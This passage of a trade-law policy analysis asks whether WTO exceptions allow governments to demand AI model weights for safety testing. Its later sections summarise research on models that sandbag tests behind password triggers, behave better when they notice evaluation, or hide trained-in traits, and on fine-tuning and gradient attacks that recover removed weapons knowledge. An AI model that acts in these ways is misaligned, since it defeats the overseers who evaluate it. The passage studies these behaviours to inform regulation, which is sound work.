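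A policy statement would not be enough. In *India – Solar Cells* (2016), India defended its preference for locally made solar equipment partly by citing national policies on energy security and sustainable growth. The Appellate Body held that the cited passages were not "laws or regulations" because they did not set out a rule with enough legal force. A government could have the same problem if it demanded model weights to check whether a developer was following a voluntary code.

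### What counts as a threat to public order?

A footnote in the WTO's services agreement lets governments invoke public order only when there is a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. The wording closely follows *Bouchereau*, a 1977 European Court of Justice case about when a country could deport a foreign worker convicted of a crime. The court reasoned that every crime disturbs public order to some extent, so a government must show something more serious than the crime itself. That ruling does not bind a WTO panel, but it helps explain the footnote's purpose. A government could not invoke public order merely because a chatbot sometimes helps people break minor laws.

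*Internet gambling and betting services* (Pérez Asinari, 2006) describes *US – Gambling* as the first WTO case in the digital environment. The case suggests that the hurdle is not very high. The United States argued that remote betting encouraged money laundering, organised crime, fraud and gambling by children. The panel treated these as matters of public morals and public order, and the Appellate Body agreed. Antigua complained that the panel had not made a separate finding on whether the threat was serious enough. The Appellate Body rejected this because the panel had already included the footnote's standard in its definition of public order.

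If organised crime on betting sites is serious enough, large-scale attacks on banks or power grids almost certainly are. *Public Policy Defences in the Name of Security* (Bao, 2026) finds a similar pattern in disputes over energy security, where WTO tribunals were more permissive the closer a claim was to the traditional idea of defence. In *EU – Energy Package* (2018), for example, a panel accepted that foreign control of gas pipelines could threaten the EU's energy supply, but the EU still lost because its rule discriminated.

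A panel should be receptive to a government that cites the risk of weapons or sabotage, because these are close to the traditional idea of security. A government that cites its dependence on American or Chinese AI companies would have a harder time convincing a panel. Velten (2020), in *The Investment Screening Regulation and Its Screening Ground "Security or Public Order"*, argues that the WTO meaning of "security or public order" undermines the aims of an EU law on screening foreign investors. One of those aims was to win better treatment for European investors abroad, which has little to do with public order.

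The threat must also exist when the government relies on the exception, since the footnote requires that a threat "is posed". No one needs to have been harmed yet. A model that can break into a power company's network poses a threat before anyone uses it to do so, but a model that might gain that ability in ten years probably does not.

### Did the government design the rule for safety?

Before asking whether a measure is necessary, a panel asks whether the government designed it to serve the purpose the government claims. For years this test was easy to pass. In *Colombia – Textiles* (2016), Colombia defended import duties on clothing and shoes as a way to fight money laundering. The Appellate Body held that a measure passes if it is "not incapable" of serving its purpose, and left closer examination to the necessity stage. An access rule would easily pass this version of the test, because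 evaluators can use the weights to look for dangerous capabilities.

The stricter approach began with a dispute over Turkey's rules on medicines. Turkey's health insurance stopped reimbursing certain foreign medicines unless the companies promised to make them in Turkey. The government argued that relying on imports could lead to long-term shortages and endanger patients. According to Weihuan Zhou's *Turkey* (2023), the panel called this risk "theoretical, abstract and hypothetical" and found that the real aim was to build up a domestic industry. It did not rule on necessity. In 2022, arbitrators who heard the appeal in place of the Appellate Body upheld the result.

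Zhou thinks the arbitrators should have overturned it. No WTO tribunal had previously rejected a health defence at the design stage alone, and the exception requires only that a measure be "necessary", with no separate design test. Zhou adds that governments often have mixed motives, so tribunals should examine the measure itself and not second-guess its aims. These objections are strong, but the next panel to face a similar defence followed the stricter approach.

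That panel was judging the US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which gave tax credits to clean energy projects. A project received a bonus if all its structural steel and iron was American and if American-made components made up a required share, which started at 40% and was due to reach 55%. China complained that the bonus discriminated against imported goods. The United States did not contest this and relied entirely on public morals. It argued that China had come to dominate renewable energy through unfair competition, forced labour, theft and coercion, and that American society regards these practices as wrong.

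The panel in *US – Certain Tax Credits Under the Inflation Reduction Act* reported in January 2026. According to Jingyuan Zhou's *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk* (2026), it reaffirmed that governments have considerable freedom to define their own public morals, and accepted that these can have economic aspects. It recognised American moral standards against theft and forced labour, which China also recognised. It did not recognise a general moral standard against unfair competition, because the United States objected to a much wider range of Chinese conduct than its own competition laws prohibit. The United States also never explained what its standard against coercion covered. Zhou adds that the panel treated economic and security concerns as different from moral ones.

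The defence failed because the panel did not believe that the government had designed the bonus to protect morals. Galbraith and Wu (2026) explain in *The WTO's Reckoning with Clean Energy Incentives* that the panel made an "objective and independent assessment" of the bonus's aims, using the text, the legislative history and the way the bonus worked, rather than asking only whether it was capable of protecting morals. The statute did not mention morals, which the panel considered relevant but not decisive. Naidu (2026) reports in *Into the Void* that the panel examined remarks by the commerce and treasury secretaries and by senators, who had talked about energy security, supply chains and manufacturing and had not justified the measure in moral terms.

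The structure of the bonus also counted against the United States. A project that used Chinese steel still received the basic tax credit, so the law still rewarded the conduct that the government called immoral. The steel condition also excluded Canada, Japan and the EU, which the United States had not accused of theft or forced labour. Up to 45% of manufactured components could still come from China, even at the strictest threshold. The panel did not go on to consider necessity or the chapeau.

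The panel report is not binding, because the United States appealed it in February 2026 to an Appellate Body that cannot hear cases. A regulator could also argue that the panel's approach conflicts with *Colombia – Textiles*. Naidu presents the new ruling as applying the original panel's method in that case, but the Appellate Body had rejected that panel's design test as too demanding. Even so, two panels in four years have looked closely at what a government was really trying to do, and a regulator should expect a third to do the same.

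### What if an AI law also promotes industry?

Many AI laws contain language that a complainant could quote as evidence of economic aims. The EU's AI Act opens with recitals, paragraphs that explain the reasons for the law. The first lists a smoother internal market and support for innovation alongside a high level of protection for health and safety. Another mentions the EU's ambition to lead the world in trustworthy AI. A complainant would also quote any speech in which a commissioner promised that the Act would help European companies compete.

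This would probably not be enough to defeat the EU. The Inflation Reduction Act didn't mention morals, whereas the AI Act names health and safety in its first article. The panel in the American case also examined the bonus, not the whole statute, so a panel judging access to weights should focus on the access power. The Commission can use that power only to check compliance or to investigate systemic risks. A European developer gains nothing when the Commission inspects a rival's model, unless the Commission passes on what it learns.

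Tribunals have also accepted the stated purpose of laws with more than one aim. In *EC – Seal Products* (2014), the Appellate Body agreed that an EU ban on seal products protected public morals, even though the ban included an exception for Inuit hunters. The EU lost that case on the chapeau because of how it treated the exception.

How a rule operates could hurt its defence more than the wording of its recitals. Suppose a government said it feared biological weapons but exempted its own national AI company, whose model was as capable as the foreign models it tested. A panel could then reason as an earlier panel did about the American steel condition, which excluded products that had nothing to do with the alleged wrong. Under the deposit rule, if the government kept the weights after testing or let its own laboratories use them, the complainant would argue that the rule was really a way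 to acquire foreign technology. A duty to delete the weights once testing ended would answer much of that argument.

The American case shows a risk for governments that rely on public morals. China submitted evidence that the United States itself used subsidies and executive orders to pursue dominance in energy, AI and semiconductors. Naidu notes that the panel thought this evidence "cast doubt" on a general American moral standard against such conduct. A government that subsidised its own AI companies would likewise struggle to argue that foreign AI subsidies were immoral. Subsidies do not weaken a claim about life and health in the same way, because a government can promote its AI industry and still worry that a model will help someone make a pathogen.

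Penalties are easier to reconcile with a safety aim than rewards. The Roosevelt Institute's *The World Trade Organization Rules Against Biden's Clean Energy Law* points out that the panel was sceptical partly because the government had used economic incentives rather than outright prohibitions. The inspection and deposit rules both compel developers to give access, whereas a law that only offered tax breaks to developers who shared their weights would be closer to the American bonus.

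Legislators also need to record their reasons early. Naidu notes that in the Colombian dispute, the panel gave little weight to official statements about money laundering because Colombia had made them only after the case began. A government planning an access rule should describe the danger in the law itself, explain how access helps to find it, and publish the evidence it relied on. That record would also help at the necessity stage.

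### How much evidence did France need?

The ruling on France's asbestos ban is still the most helpful one for a regulator. Canada argued that France had not measured the risk from the products that still contained asbestos, mostly cement in which the fibres are tightly bound. The Appellate Body answered that Article XX(b) does not require a government to quantify a risk, and that evidence can show a danger's nature and seriousness in words. It also described the protection of human life and health as important in the highest degree, which makes a strict measure easier to justify.

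The Appellate Body added that a government may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion if it comes from qualified and respected sources, so a panel does not have to decide which side has stronger evidence. This could help a government defending an AI rule, because specialists disagree sharply about the larger dangers. France did not need to rely on a minority opinion, though, because all four scientists the panel consulted agreed that the asbestos products were dangerous. The Appellate Body therefore did not have to decide how far a government can rely on one.

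The same ruling confirmed that each government chooses its own level of protection, meaning how much risk it will accept. France had chosen to halt the spread of asbestos-related disease. Canada could dispute whether the ban was needed to achieve that, but could not argue that France should have accepted more risk. By the same reasoning, a government could decide that no model on its market may give meaningful help to someone making a biological weapon, even if other governments tolerated some risk.

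A panel will still look at whether the government's actions match its stated aim. South Korea once required shops to sell either domestic or imported beef, but not both, to prevent fraud about where the beef came from. In *Korea – Various Measures on Beef* (2000), the Appellate Body doubted that Korea was trying to eliminate this fraud completely, because doing so would probably require a total ban on imports, which Korea had not imposed. It inferred that Korea wanted only to reduce the fraud considerably.

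An AI regulator could run into the same problem with open-weight models. If the government claimed to accept no risk from biological misuse but let people distribute these models without testing, a panel would probably infer that it did accept some risk. If the stated aim were as vague as "trustworthy AI", the panel would have to work out the level of protection itself. The government would do better to name the capability it wants to keep off the market and apply that limit to every model that might have the capability.

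### The stricter rules for food

Governments have found it much harder to defend food rules. The WTO's Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS) covers risks from pests, diseases, additives and toxins. It requires governments to base their measures on scientific principles and a risk assessment. This is an obligation, not an exception, and a government cannot satisfy it by citing a general fear.

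The EU's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones failed this test in *EC – Hormones* (1998). The Appellate Body accepted that a government could rely on a minority scientific opinion, as it later did in a dispute over asbestos. But the general studies the EU cited showed only that the hormones could cause cancer, not that residues in meat posed this risk to people. One scientist did estimate that risk, but not from studies of meat from treated cattle. In *Australia – Salmon* (1998), which concerned a ban on uncooked salmon, the Appellate Body held that an assessment of a disease risk must consider how likely the disease is to spread, not just whether it could.

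In the hormones ruling, the Appellate Body held that the risks to be assessed include those in the real world where people live and work, not just those that scientists can measure in a laboratory. In that case, they included the risk that farmers might misuse the hormones. An AI regulator could cite this passage to show that deliberate misuse of a product is a proper subject of risk assessment.

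USMCA has its own chapter on food and plant safety, and a panel applied it in December 2024 to Mexico's restrictions on genetically modified corn. A February 2023 presidential decree had banned this corn in dough and tortillas and required officials to phase it out in other foods and animal feed. The panel upheld all seven American claims. It found that Mexico had not based the restrictions on international standards or a proper risk assessment.

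Mexico also invoked exceptions for public morals, the conservation of natural resources and its duties to Indigenous peoples, for whom native corn has great cultural importance. The panel found that none of them justified the restrictions. It accepted that Mexico's concerns were genuine and suggested that Mexico pursue them through an updated risk assessment. This means that neither a sincere aim nor the exceptions removed the need for evidence.

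Neither set of food rules applies to an AI model, and the source code clauses don't require a risk assessment. A complainant could cite the corn report only to persuade a panel that safety claims deserve close scrutiny. The Turkish medicines case is a bigger danger for a regulator, because the panel asked for strong evidence under the general exceptions themselves. At one point it wrote that Turkey had to show "a substantial degree of probability" that shortages would occur. The arbitrators concluded that the panel had actually applied a lower standard, but they did not expressly reject the phrase, and Weihuan Zhou thinks a future panel could use it.

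An AI rule would most likely face a standard between those applied in the asbestos and food cases. The government would need evidence from qualified people that models of the kind it regulates can cause the harm it describes. It would not have to calculate the chance of an attack or show that most experts agree.

### What can a regulator prove about AI now?

The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had compromised its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The institute had hardened the network and had not planted a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run was $168.

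Under the asbestos ruling, the institute's test results should be enough evidence for a government that wants to examine models of similar ability. A complainant would stress that nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. A real company with an alert security team would be a harder target. These points reduce the risk but do not make it hypothetical. The institute tested the ability to attack, which is what the government wants to regulate, and many companies defend their networks poorly. A thief would also run stolen weights without safeguards.

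The evidence on biological weapons is more mixed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks related to making a virus. Some could use AI models and the rest had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

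A complainant could say that this trial is the best direct test available and that it found no significant help from AI. Tribunals in the food cases preferred specific studies like this one to general evidence, and evidence that models know a lot about biology is general. The regulator could answer that so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group did better on most of the individual tasks, and a pooled estimate put its chance of success on a typical task at about 1.4 times the other group's, although the uncertainty range included the possibility of no effect. The models dated from mid-2025 and were well behind those on the market at the end of 2026. The trial also tested beginners, so it doesn't show whether AI helps people who already have some training.

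The regulator could also cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. This is good evidence that the developers took the danger seriously, but it does not show that their tests found one. In *EC – Hormones*, the Appellate Body refused to count theoretical uncertainty as a risk, since science can never prove that a substance is completely safe.

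A panel applying the asbestos ruling would probably accept the biological danger as real. One trial of older models does not show that newer ones are harmless, and a government can rely on qualified experts who are more worried. But the government would have a much stronger case if it ran a similar trial with current models, ideally before adopting the rule.

### Can a government act before anything has gone wrong?

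The general exceptions do not require a government to wait for deaths before acting. No AI model is known to have caused a catastrophe, and a complainant would call some of the dangers science fiction, but the Turkish panel accepted that a risk may lie in the future, as long as it is "more than a merely hypothetical possibility". Turkey lost because the panel was not convinced that relying on imports would produce a long-term shortage. Weihuan Zhou finds that conclusion hard to reconcile with the disruption of medicine supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. If he is right, the panel demanded too much proof of risks that governments have good reason to prepare for.

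Loss of control is the hardest danger to prove by this standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records wide disagreement among experts about how likely it is, and judges that systems at the time lacked the abilities it would require. Models have improved quickly since the report appeared in February. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in the summer of 2026 are evidence that an AI system can cause harm its developer did not intend, but they did not involve a system that nobody could stop. It would be safer for a government to present loss of control as one of several dangers that the same examination can detect than to rely on it alone.

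Access rules also have an advantage over the measures in most of the earlier cases, because their purpose is to find out whether a model is dangerous. France banned asbestos and Mexico banned a kind of corn, so it was reasonable to ask what evidence they already had. If a panel demanded proof of danger in each model before allowing access, the regulator could never carry out the examination that might supply that proof. Evidence that models of similar ability are dangerous should be enough. This argument helps the inspection rule more than the deposit rule, which also covers developers whose models are too weak to pose these dangers.

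The SPS Agreement does not apply to AI, but it offers a useful example. When scientific evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 lets a government adopt a provisional measure based on the information it has. The government must then seek better evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. GATT and GATS have no equivalent provision, and the Appellate Body held in *EC – Hormones* that the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act before the science is certain, does not override treaty obligations. But a government could write similar requirements into its own law, such as publishing its evaluators' findings and reviewing the access rule every few years. The seven-year limit in S. 2938 would have a similar effect.

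## Is access to weights necessary for the safety aim?

A government that convinces a panel the danger is real must also show that its rule is "necessary" to address that danger. The word has a technical meaning in trade law, and whether a demand for model weights meets it depends partly on what evaluators can learn from the weights that they could not learn by prompting the model.

### How necessary is "necessary"?

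In *Korea – Various Measures on Beef* (2000), the WTO's Appellate Body described a scale running from measures that merely contribute to a government's aim to measures that are indispensable to it. A necessary measure lies "significantly closer to the pole of 'indispensable'". A regulator therefore has to show that access to weights is more than useful for finding dangerous models, but not that it is the only way to find them.

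The panel places a measure on the scale of necessity by weighing the importance of its aim, its contribution to that aim and its harm to trade. A strict measure is easier to accept when its aim is vital or its contribution is large, and a measure that barely affects imports needs less justification.

Korea's rule requiring separate shops for imported beef failed this test. The rule made it harder for butchers to pass off cheap imported beef as Korean. But Korea relied on ordinary policing, such as record-keeping, investigations and fines, to stop the same fraud with pork and seafood, and with beef in restaurants, which sold about 45% of the imported beef. The Appellate Body took this as a sign that ordinary policing could work in butchers' shops too. Korea lost despite objecting that investigations uncover fraud only after it has happened.

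An AI regulator could face a similar comparison. If a government demanded weights from chatbot developers but accepted written test reports from makers of biological design software that posed the same danger, a panel could infer that written reports were good enough for chatbots. Korea's argument about prevention would be stronger for AI, though, because a court can stop a butcher's fraud with a fine, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

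### What counts as a contribution?

The WTO's Appellate Body said most about how to assess a measure's contribution to its aim in *Brazil – Retreaded Tyres* (2007). The European Communities argued that the panel should have calculated how many waste tyres Brazil's import ban would prevent. The Appellate Body disagreed, holding that a panel may assess a contribution qualitatively or quantitatively. However, because an import ban restricts trade about as much as any measure can, the ban had to make a "material contribution" to Brazil's aim, rather than a marginal one.

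A government can show a material contribution with existing data, projections, or reasoning from hypotheses it has tested against evidence. Brazil reasoned that without imported retreads, drivers would buy new tyres, which last longer, or tyres that Brazilian companies had retreaded from used local ones. Either way, fewer tyres would become waste. The panel checked the steps, including whether Brazilian companies had the capacity to retread local tyres. The Appellate Body accepted this reasoning but said estimates would have strengthened it.

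The Appellate Body also accepted that some problems need several measures working together, whose separate effects are hard to isolate at first. Brazil's ban worked alongside a ban on importing used tyres and a duty on manufacturers and importers to dispose of five waste tyres for every four new ones. The Appellate Body would not treat one part of this policy as a substitute for another, because removing any part would weaken the whole.

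A regulator could similarly defend access to weights by arguing that some models have dangerous capabilities that queries do not reveal, that evaluators with access to the weights can find them, and that somebody then acts on the findings. The last step depends on the country's other laws, because the inspection and deposit rules only produce information. A government with no power to make a developer fix or withdraw a dangerous model would struggle to show that either rule makes anyone safer. The EU has that power, since the Commission can keep a model off the market. Researchers have tested the earlier steps, which are technical.

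### What can an evaluator do with the weights?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) made the case for deeper access when outside audits of the leading models relied mainly on queries. Its argument starts from the number of prompts a user could type. According to *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025), there are more possible prompts of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) than particles in the known universe. An evaluator who can only send prompts therefore tests a tiny sample of them, chosen partly by guesswork. If a model breaks into a test network, the evaluator has proved that it can, but a failure could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the evaluator asked in the wrong way.

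Access to the weights makes several further tests possible:

- **Gradient-based attacks.** A gradient measures how a small change in one part of a calculation would change the result. The evaluator picks a forbidden answer, runs the model's calculation backwards to see which changes to the prompt would make that answer more likely, changes the prompt accordingly and repeats. An evaluator without gradients has to find such prompts by trial and error.
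- **Reading activations.** Activations are the model's internal states. The evaluator records them while the model gives answers known to be honest or dishonest, then trains a small program, called a probe, to tell the two apart. The probe can then check answers whose honesty nobody knows.
- **Altering activations.** The evaluator identifies a pattern of activations that accompanies some behaviour, such as recognising a test, and suppresses it while the model runs. Researchers call this steering.
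- **Fine-tuning.** The evaluator briefly retrains the model on a few examples of a task and tests it again. If performance jumps after very little training, the model probably had most of the ability already.

Fine-tuning does not always require access to the weights, because some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service. A complainant would argue that a regulator could use the same method.

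### Do these tests find what queries miss?

Che and colleagues took Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, and used eight methods to remove its knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon. They saved several versions from each method and added one that other researchers had published, for a total of 65 models. They then tried to bring the knowledge back with 11 attacks. Five changed only the prompt, and six tampered with the model's activations or weights.

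The original model answered 70% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. The best version from each method scored between 24% and 32%, not far from the 25% expected from guessing. For seven of the eight methods, the best prompt-based attack raised the score to between 27% and 39%, and the best tampering attack to between 57% and 71%. The eighth method resisted tampering but badly damaged the model's general abilities. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples.

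This is strong evidence that a model can appear to lack dangerous knowledge while retaining most of it. The gap between queries and tampering may be wider than measured, because two of the five prompt-based attacks used gradients, which a black-box evaluator would not have.

A complainant would reply that customers of a closed model usually cannot tamper with it, so the hidden knowledge may never reach them. Che and colleagues tested whether tampering results also help predict what can happen in ordinary use. The stronger of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt-based attack on 64 of the 65 models. When the UK AI Security Institute contributed prompt-based attacks that most of the team had not seen, fine-tuning still matched or beat them on 60. An evaluator could therefore use fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what a clever user might one day extract. Tampering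 was less useful for predicting exactly how well prompts would work. Adding its results to those of other prompt-based attacks raised the correlation with the worst case from 0.77 to 0.83. All the models were derived from one small model, so the figures may not apply to the largest ones.

Models can also hide abilities by deliberately performing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could detect this. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on tests unless the prompt contained a trigger such as a password. A second team spent 160 hours of work reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes. It identified one sandbagging model, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three normal models.

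The second team then got 80 more hours and permission to retrain the models. It still classified only two of the five correctly, partly because honest models sometimes improved with training too. But training on a single correct example of the task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. This matters more to a safety regulator than the poor score, because the regulator mainly wants to know what a model can do, whether or not it was sandbagging. Training on other tasks did not work, so the evaluator needs a correct example of the dangerous task itself. Models that underperform without having been trained to might also be harder to unlock than ones that researchers trained to respond to a password.

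Models also sometimes notice they are being tested and behave better as a result. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers could steer an open model, and suppressing its awareness of the test barely changed the result, which gave them some reason to trust it. They could not steer Claude 4.5 Haiku, a closed model that noticed tests more often than any other in their sample, so they could not tell whether its good score meant it was well behaved or only acting that way for the test.

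*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which could steer its own models by changing their activations, increased unsafe behaviour in a Claude 4.5 model by suppressing its awareness of being tested. The model had shown almost no unsafe behaviour in standard tests. The paper's main result, however, is that steering a model into misbehaving does not prove that any prompt could do the same. Prompts can also work better than steering. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), telling a model that it was not being evaluated almost eliminated its test-related behaviour, while steering had a weaker effect.

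### When are queries enough?

Developers have long argued that testing a system's outputs is better than looking inside it. Google made this argument about source code in 2021 while lobbying on the EU's draft AI Act. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated, but later experiments support it for some risks.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much each extra layer of access helps an auditor. For three tasks, they trained small neural networks as auditors and varied each auditor's size, number of queries and access to the model's internals.

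| Task | Models audited | What more access added | What else helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating unequal treatment of two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Very little: the error fell by 0.01 to 0.03 | More queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for larger auditors |
| Detecting a developer that swaps in a false response | 1,500 small classifiers | A lot: with only the final prediction, the auditor did no better than chance | More queries, up to about 100 per model |
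| Detecting lies by a chatbot | Four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | A lot from the first internal layer, almost nothing from further layers | More transcripts, especially without internal access |

The researchers scored lie detection on a scale where 0.5 means chance and 1 means perfect. With 3,000 transcripts and no access to internal layers, the auditor scored 0.90. With access to one layer, it scored 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Auditors with full access and the most data scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on, but averaged only 0.67 on new kinds. On some of the new kinds, extra access made the results worse.

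Both sides in a trade dispute could cite these findings. A regulator could point out that, at least in these simple classifiers, a developer can feed false responses to an evaluator who sees only final answers. A complainant could reply that a few activations gave most of the benefit in the chatbot test. Goyal and colleagues did not test what access to the weights would add beyond activations, and none of their tasks involved fine-tuning or weapons-related abilities.

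Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) give the complainant better evidence in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden traits, such as a secret political loyalty, and trained the models not to admit to it. An AI investigator tried to find the trait using different tools. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The three best tools were all black-box methods in which a second model generated many varied prompts, and they raised the rate to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%. Tools that read or steered activations helped on some models but not others, and one steering tool cut the rate to 22.3%.

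A regulator could answer that the investigators were looking for hidden traits, not hidden abilities, and that their white-box tools did not include fine-tuning. The best black-box tools also did things an ordinary chat window doesn't allow, such as writing the first words of the model's reply. Still, the experiment makes it hard to defend the claim that looking inside a model always works better.

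*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) concludes that auditors should have at least black-box access and often don't need access to a developer's entire process. Queries are cheaper, work on any type of model and expose fewer secrets. For audits of discrimination, where the outputs are the problem, a panel would probably find that access to weights contributes little. Access to weights contributes much more when the regulator needs to rule out a dangerous ability, because queries can confirm that a model has the ability but are poor at showing that it doesn't.

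### What does access cost?

A panel weighs a rule's effect on trade, so the secrecy of weights matters mainly because it influences whether foreign developers will enter the market. The direct burdens of access are moderate. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) identify the staff time needed to set up secure access and supervise evaluators, and the risk that evaluators who work with several companies will carry know-how between them. They think developers can manage these problems with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, logs and on-site reading rooms.

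How long a rule delays a model's release depends on how the government writes it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 got only about a week. A month's wait matters in an industry that releases models so often, and the developer may change the model in the meantime. But neither the inspection rule nor the deposit rule makes a developer wait for test results. The deposit rule delays release only until the evaluator has a copy.

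Theft is a more serious risk. A thief who copies the weights can cheaply remove the model's safeguards with the same kind of fine-tuning that evaluators use. *TamperBench* (2026) describes this kind of tampering as increasingly accessible, at a time when leading developers warn that their closed models may be approaching dangerous levels of ability. Charnock and colleagues note that even without a copy of the weights, an evaluator with white-box access could use gradients and activations to reconstruct parts of a model, though they consider the danger smaller when the weights stay on the developer's servers.

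If 20 countries adopted the deposit rule, thieves would have 20 more copies of the weights to target, and the least secure copy would determine the risk of theft. The developer would have to consider all of these rules, while a trade panel would judge only one country's.

Theft could also reduce the rule's contribution to safety. If someone stole a deposited model that could help people make a pathogen, the rule would have helped spread a dangerous capability it was meant to detect. In the tyres dispute, the Appellate Body held that a panel must consider the risks that a proposed alternative creates, such as toxic substances leaking from landfills. It would be odd to ignore the risks that the challenged measure creates.

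Some developers might stay out of the market rather than comply, but no government has tried the deposit rule, so there is no direct evidence of how many would. Complying means risking weights that earn income everywhere to keep the income from one country, so developers are more likely to withdraw from a small market than from the EU or the United States. If most foreign developers left, the complainant would argue that the rule had the effect of an import ban, and the panel would probably require it to make a material contribution to the safety aim.

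### How do the two rules compare?

| Factor | Inspection rule | Deposit rule |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of the aim | Highest where lives are at risk, lower for fraud or discrimination | The same |
| Contribution to the aim | Substantial for models that may have dangerous abilities | Adds independent and repeated testing, but also covers models too weak to be dangerous |
| Effect on trade | Small: staff time and some exposure of secrets | Possibly severe, if developers withdraw |
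| Risk the rule creates | Small, because no copy leaves the developer | Theft of the deposited copy |

The inspection rule should pass this stage for models that may help people make weapons or attack essential services. The aim is as important as any that tribunals have considered, fine-tuning reveals abilities that prompting does not, and the effect on trade is slight. The regulator would weaken its case by ordering access it did not need. An order to examine weights for discrimination would be hard to defend, as would one that let evaluators read activations but not fine-tune the model. Each order should name the danger and the tests that require access.

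The deposit rule's main difficulty is that evaluators could learn nearly as much on the developer's own systems. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator can run any process on the model but cannot copy its parameters. In their comparison, this allows every test of the model that full access allows.

A copy of the weights still lets the evaluator test without the developer watching, repeat a test months later, and be sure that the responses come from the model it holds. These advantages matter most if the regulator has reason to distrust the developer and much less if the developer cooperates. Distrust of a few developers cannot justify a rule that applies to all of them.

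A panel might still accept the deposit rule if most foreign developers complied and the evaluator's security was excellent, because the rule would then restrict trade much less than a ban. The government would have a better chance if it limited the rule to models that had already shown dangerous abilities in ordinary tests. As written, the rule also covers models that nobody thinks are dangerous, and for those it contributes almost nothing to safety that could justify the risk of theft.

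## Would a less restrictive form of access do as well?

The last step of the necessity test compares a rule with other measures the government could have taken. The deposit rule is harder to defend in this comparison than the inspection rule, but a complainant could propose a measure less restrictive than either.

### What makes an alternative count?

In *US – Gambling* (2005), the panel accepted that the American bans on remote betting served public morals but held that the United States had not shown they were necessary, because it had refused Antigua's invitation to discuss other ways of controlling the risks. The WTO's Appellate Body reversed this finding, reasoning that a panel cannot compare negotiation with a ban because the result of negotiation is uncertain. Antigua had named no other suitable alternative, and the Appellate Body found the bans necessary, although the United States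 then failed under the chapeau. By the same reasoning, a regulator that demanded weights from an American developer would not fail the necessity test merely because it had not negotiated with the United States first.

Once a complainant names a concrete alternative, the government can respond by showing that it is not reasonably available because it is "merely theoretical", the government is unable to adopt it, or it would impose an undue burden such as prohibitive cost or substantial technical difficulty. The government can also show that the alternative would not achieve the government's chosen level of protection.

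A government that rejects a less restrictive alternative as too burdensome needs evidence of the burden, as *China – Publications and Audiovisual Products* (2009) shows. China allowed only certain state-owned companies to import books, newspapers and discs, and made those companies check the content for banned material. The United States proposed that the Chinese government do the checking itself and let other companies import. China objected that this would require many trained reviewers but offered little evidence of the cost, and the Appellate Body upheld the finding that the alternative was reasonably available.

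An alternative can therefore shift work onto the government. A regulator that claimed it could not afford to send testers to California would need figures to prove it. The FRONTIER Act's reliance on private verifiers comes closest to the Chinese system. A complainant could propose that officials do the testing instead, so that fewer outsiders see the developer's secrets. The United States would then have to show why it could not hire enough officials.

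Australia succeeded with the second answer. It requires tobacco companies to sell cigarettes in drab packs without logos. The complainants proposed higher taxes, a higher minimum age for buyers, better information campaigns or official vetting of each pack design instead. In 2018 the panel in *Australia – Plain Packaging* found that the complainants had not shown that any of these would contribute as much to reducing smoking. One reason was that Australia already taxed tobacco and ran campaigns, and doing more of either would not make the packs less appealing. In 2020 the Appellate Body criticised parts of the panel's analysis but upheld the result. A complainant is similarly unlikely to defeat an access rule by proposing heavier fines for misusing AI, because fines would not help a regulator find out what a model can do.

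The complainants against Australia had the burden of proof under Article 2.2 of the TBT Agreement, an advantage that an AI regulator relying on the general exceptions would lack. The evidence about different kinds of access is thin. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, found little data on what people gain from sampling a model's outputs, inspecting it, fine-tuning it or modifying it. Later experiments have filled part of the gap, but mostly with small or open models. If nobody can show whether a less restrictive form of access would detect a danger, the regulator is likely to win under the TBT Agreement and lose under GATS.

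The table rates the alternatives a complainant might propose. No panel has considered any of them for an AI rule, so the ratings are estimates.

| Alternative | Main weakness | Against the inspection rule | Against the deposit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
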